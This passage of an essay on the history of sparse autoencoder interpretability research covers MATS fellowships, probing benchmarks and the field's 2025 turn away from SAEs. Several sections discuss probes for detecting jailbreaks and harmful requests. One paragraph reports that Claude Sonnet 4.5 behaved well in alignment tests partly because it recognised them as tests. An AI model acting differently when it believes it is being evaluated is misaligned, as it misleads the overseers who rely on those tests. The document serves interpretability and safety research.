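SAE research would very likely have grown even without the fellowships, because three of the leading AI companies put substantial staff and computing power into it within a year of *Towards Monosemanticity*. The basic improvements in design and the demonstrations on commercial models would have come anyway, and the demonstrations would surely have drawn in newcomers even without stipends.

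Company support had its own risks. OpenAI's study came from its Superalignment team, whose leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left before the study was finished. The researchers thank another manager for supporting them afterwards. Outsiders could not build directly on the most impressive results, because GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary, and Anthropic did not publish the size of its model. OpenAI helped by releasing SAEs for GPT-2 small, but that model was already five years old.

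The companies also left many questions open, and some companies wanted outsiders to work on them. Anthropic's January update lists problems its team did not expect to get to soon, such as building small models that show alternatives to superposition. *Gemma Scope* ends with a much longer list by Nanda. Its questions include whether SAEs find a model's true concepts, whether they beat simpler methods on practical tasks, and whether the circuit method of Marks and colleagues can work on larger models.

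Fellows in the summer 2024 cohort worked on several of these. Dmitrii Kharlapenko and Stepan Shabalin, with Conmy and Nanda as co-authors, adapted the circuit method to a model with 30 times as many parameters. Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau, also with Conmy, used SAEs to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model, and found that the side effects were at least as bad as those of an existing method. The list and the projects date from the same summer and involve the same mentors, so the fellows probably heard these ideas in person before they could read them.

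The companies did little of the work of checking SAEs, such as studying absorption and whether latents are basic units. They also left most of the shared infrastructure to others. OpenAI built a viewer for its own SAEs, but Google DeepMind relied on Neuronpedia. Universities could have done more of both. *Sparse Feature Circuits* is as useful as anything the fellows produced in those months, and it became the basis for one of the fellows' later tests of SAE quality. But the paper used a 70-million-parameter model and identified training SAEs as the main obstacle to using larger models.

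Without the fellowships, researchers would probably still have developed larger dictionaries and better thresholds in 2024, and Google DeepMind would probably still have released a public collection of SAEs, though perhaps without transcoders. Fewer people would have examined what the SAEs had learned, and their flaws would have taken longer to find.

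## The turn away from sparse autoencoders since 2025

For his invited talk on SAEs in December 2024, Nanda planned to cover how well they worked and "the biggest problems with them". Three months later, his team at Google DeepMind cut back its research on the method. According to agarriga, Lee Sharkey's group also gave up on SAEs, for theoretical reasons, and began decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations.

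Nanda and Sharkey had probably done more than any other mentors to bring SAEs into MATS. What their fellows did next is therefore a test of how much mentors mattered, though an imperfect one, since the fellows could also have been responding to evidence against SAEs that was available to everyone.

### Probing with and without SAEs

Some of that evidence came from the fellowships. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs improve probes, simple classifiers like the ones Chanin and colleagues trained to detect first letters. Researchers can use probes to look for deception or harmful requests, so better ones would have practical value. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at MIT, led the project in Nanda's stream, and MATS's page for the paper lists Engels as the fellow.

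"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Both kinds of probe predicted the answer from Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text, taken from one layer. The ordinary probe used the activation itself, while the SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

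The team then imagined a practitioner choosing among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and scores it on separate test data. The team repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, the average test score should rise. This design guards against the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to get the best test score.

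With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues weren't surprised, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They had hoped SAEs would help when the data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" answers from 5% to 95%, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAEs gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

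SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. When the team translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase.

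Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its researchers had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on 60 datasets.

| What the probes could use | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Last token only, for both | 2.2% |
| Whole text for the SAE probe, last token for the ordinary probe | 19.6% |
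| Whole text or last token, for both | 8.7% |

More than half of the SAE probe's wins disappeared once the ordinary probe could also use the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe a pattern in which an SAE seemed promising, they searched for a stronger simple method, and the advantage vanished. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win".

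One positive result mostly held up. A sparse autoencoder latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the latent was often right. By majority vote, three language models judged about a quarter of a sample of the labels to be wrong. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them.

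A reader of the post argued that even a perfect SAE might do badly in this comparison, because the model may not represent the answer to a given question with just a few concepts, while an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. The team had also used the same layer for every task. Someone conceded in a reply that this slightly favoured the ordinary probes, but doubted that it mattered much. The objection about the perfect SAE is harder to answer. According to the paper, even a model's true features might help only slightly with probing. The results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs as probes, but weaker evidence that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts.

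### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Nanda's team had meanwhile run its own test on a single safety-relevant task: detecting harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and held out 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

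An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE latent did worse even on the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could match the ordinary probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected it to do better there, because they thought a probe built from a few clear concepts would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

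The researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to test whether the SAE was losing relevant information. This probe scored about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The SAE was therefore discarding information that mattered mainly when the jailbreaks differed from those in the training data.

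SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to detect question marks, and the team found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Correcting such differences improved the data for both kinds of probe, so the comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

The team called the probing results disheartening but said they did not justify a change of direction by themselves. They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues, the study by Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous biology knowledge, and AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods outperformed SAEs. MATS fellows working with Nanda or Arthur Conmy had produced two of these three, and so supplied some of the evidence that changed their mentors' minds.

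Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". They planned to study what changes inside a model during later training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing before they answer. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and encouraged work on known flaws.

### What the standard scores missed

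The companies had spent much of 2024 on SAE designs that rebuilt activations more accurately with fewer active latents. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this had made SAEs more useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data and scored them on eight measures. One measure tests whether editing latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language.

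Reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity was a poor predictor of the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design from Bart Bussmann, Nanda and others, reconstructed less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including feature absorption. In most designs, though not in Matryoshka SAEs, larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions but separated concepts less cleanly.

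The nested design reduces absorption by making a small part of the dictionary reconstruct the activation unaided, then a larger part that includes it, and so on:

reconstruction loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

In the earlier calculation, the activation for "short" was s + t, where s means "starts with S" and t stands for the word itself. Suppose the smallest part of the dictionary contains only the latent for s. If that latent fires, the first term is 1, because only t is missing. If it doesn't fire because a more specific latent has absorbed s, the first term is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss and reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.59α, so at ordinary penalty strengths it no longer lowers the total loss.

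This is good evidence that some of the flaws were fixable, although the benefit depended on the model. One SAEBench measure tests how well switching off latents removes an unwanted correlation. On this measure, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on Gemma 2 2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Simple methods still outperformed SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs as probes, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

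SAEBench was itself a fellowship project, done at MATS with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Nanda supervised it with Sam Marks, who had by then joined Anthropic.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol report a different weakness in automatic interpretability scores, which were about as high for SAE latents from randomized networks as for those from trained ones. They randomized Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by replacing the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. To score the latents, they had a language model explain 100 from each SAE and use each explanation to judge where the latent fired.

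A network with random weights can still pass on patterns in its input. If a word always enters as the same list of numbers, a latent can learn to detect that word, and "fires on this word" is an easy explanation to check. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. The SAEs therefore captured a difference between trained and random networks, but the score didn't reflect it. This supports agarriga's view that the result reveals more about automatic scoring than about SAEs. Anthropic's test with shuffled weights had exposed the same problem in October 2023, but researchers kept using such scores.

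Reconstruction scores can be misleading in the same way. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but missed more than 90% of the true features.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

In *Position*, the most developed defence of SAEs, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of these results but point out that the failed tests all start from a concept chosen in advance. In AxBench, for instance, researchers listed 500 concepts, then tried to detect each one in text and to make Gemma 2 2B write about it. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, and asking for a concept in the prompt steered the model's output better than turning up an SAE latent.

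Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. For example, a researcher with no particular theory may want to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE trained on headlines produces a long list of candidates, such as protests or "how to" instructions, and the researcher can check which predict clicks. A probe can't do this, because the researcher has to choose the concept beforehand.

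This distinction explains the pattern of results well, but the five people who drew it also wrote the main study they cite as a success. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one researcher agreed that SAEs could suggest hypotheses but questioned whether they did so better than methods that take fewer resources and don't look inside the model. Answering that would require comparing SAEs with simple methods, the same kind of test that SAE probes failed.

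The evidence against steering with SAEs has also weakened. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled examples, rather than a language model's descriptions, to help choose latents. SAEs then did much better than AxBench had reported, though they were "still not fully competitive with prompting".

Anthropic has kept using SAEs, which its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Its researchers take a conversation in which Claude did something worrying, look for the latents that were active, and use them to search other conversations or trace how the behaviour arose. They also used SAEs in the published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

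They complain that the method is unwieldy, because even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of which track only grammar or particular words. A project in the company's own fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. A language model preferred the averaged latents 77% of the time when asked which described a message more completely. The averaged latents were less useful for picking out a particular message from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

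Simple methods have sometimes outperformed SAEs at Anthropic too. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in the company's alignment tests, partly because it could tell they were tests. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when Anthropic's researchers weakened this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE.

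### What Nanda's fellows studied next

Nanda's grants began to change before or around the time of his team's announcement. In 2024 he gave $70,000 to three SAE projects through Manifund. Around the start of 2025 he paid $11,000 for a month of research on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. His only later grant with a clear link to SAEs was $6,800 for SAELens and related tools. In 2026 he gave $19,200 to a project in his MATS stream to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

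His advice to applicants changed as well. In the summer of 2025 he told them he had become fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models. He wrote that SAEs were still useful, but that it was easy to waste effort on them when something simpler would work. Applicants therefore had good reason to consider research on other methods.

Fellows did take up other subjects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda described *Thought anchors*, a paper by two of his fellows, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, on which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. They had the model continue about 100 times from just before a sentence and about 100 times from just after it, then compared the results. This method needs no access to the network's activations.

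Publications took longer to change. The *Sparse Coding* entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research lists 43 pieces of work, 12 of them with Nanda as an author. Fellows from the summer of 2024 are the first authors of at least six of those 12. Papers from Nanda's stream therefore kept appearing for months after he had lost enthusiasm, so a count by publication date would put the turn too late.

MATS as a whole has also broadened. Its 2026 home page lists seven tracks, including biological risk, computer security and founding new organisations. Interpretability is one of six examples of research within a single track. But the staff had decided in early 2024 to reduce interpretability's share, before most of the negative results, so disappointment with SAEs can't be the only reason for the change. The page still features Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper as an example of fellows' work.

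Comparing the number of SAE projects in each cohort would be a better test, but those counts don't seem to exist. The available evidence suggests that Nanda's stream changed direction within about a year after he changed his mind, as one would expect if the mentor largely sets the topic.

### Work elsewhere

SAE research outside the fellowships did not shrink. The number of new posts on LessWrong's SAE list fell by more than half in 2025, but the number of studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey almost tripled that year and rose again in 2026. Publication delays could explain much of the 2025 increase, but they are less likely to explain the 2026 increase, because many of those studies must have started after Google DeepMind's announcement.

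The two counts measure different kinds of output, and some researchers who used to write forum posts may have begun to write papers instead. The survey also leaves out work on images and biology. Still, the number of posts fell on the forum where fellows publish while the number of academic papers rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field depended on MATS.

The emphasis changed too. Of the 43 items in *Sparse Coding*, six deal with images or with models that combine images and text, and several others try to improve steering or remove unwanted knowledge. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether the benchmarks can be trusted, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theoretical account of what a basic feature is. Work on steering continued into November with *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*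 (2026). Google DeepMind, whose researchers had lost enthusiasm for SAEs, continued to supply them to others by releasing Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

Mentors are only one possible cause of this split. Safety researchers have reason to care that SAEs are poor at detecting jailbreaks, but social scientists looking for patterns in headlines have little. The two groups may have read the same papers and drawn different but sensible conclusions.

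The Anthropic Fellows Program is a closer comparison, because its fellows also work on AI safety and had access to the same negative results. Their mentors still used SAEs every day, and at least one project in the programme was still trying to improve SAEs in 2026. This suggests that mentors influenced whether fellows worked on SAEs, but it is only one project, and Anthropic had already paid to train SAEs on its own models, so continuing the work cost it less.

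If fellowships created the boom, sparse autoencoder research should have fallen steeply everywhere when mentors lost interest, and that hasn't happened. Fellowships could still have created the early surge, since research in a field can continue after whatever started it is gone.

### Whether the field invested too much

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They were the most prominent researchers to say so. They thought the large investment made most sense while SAEs might still transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely to them.

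By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had become harsher about its own work, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity. Its members had taken up SAEs in the hope of making any activation readable, but felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether this was possible.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". In the interview itself, Nanda said the field had a "pretty strong fixation on one level of abstraction", but he didn't think anyone was wrong to work at that level. Nanda influenced the boom as much as anyone, so his criticism deserves to be taken seriously, although he was judging with hindsight.

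Others, including agarriga, think the reaction is an overcorrection. He considers SAEs the best attempt so far to separate the concepts a language model uses, even though they never helped in his own research. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Marks agreed that people who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model should change their minds substantially. He had never expected one, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and partial understanding should already be useful. Kantamneni and Engels thought it reasonable to keep working towards a better kind of SAE, but saw little evidence that current ones were useful.

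A different defence is that SAEs were promising, and that testing them was cheap and quick enough to be worthwhile even if they disappointed. The fellowships' share was certainly cheap. At the $22,400 that Manifund's donors paid for each extra MATS place in the winter of 2023–24, ten fellows would cost $224,000. The total was much larger. Companies had spent heavily on computing power for projects like Gemma Scope, and by the 2025 review's estimate, the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working full-time on sparse coding. MATS staff had put the technical field at about 500 people the year before. The main sacrifice was probably skilled researchers' time, because most of them could have worked on something else.

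The claim that the test came quickly is harder to defend. Sixteen months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, which needed only public SAEs, ordinary datasets and standard classifiers. Gemma Scope had been available for just six of those months, but Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, released in February 2024, already made a rougher comparison with simple probes possible.

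A commenter on Google DeepMind's post recalled a project from the summer 2023 MATS cohort that nearly made the comparison even earlier. The team tested simple ways of finding a concept's direction. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it worked very well, both for detecting the concept and for steering the model. The team left out SAEs, which Cunningham was developing in the same cohort, because they were so new.
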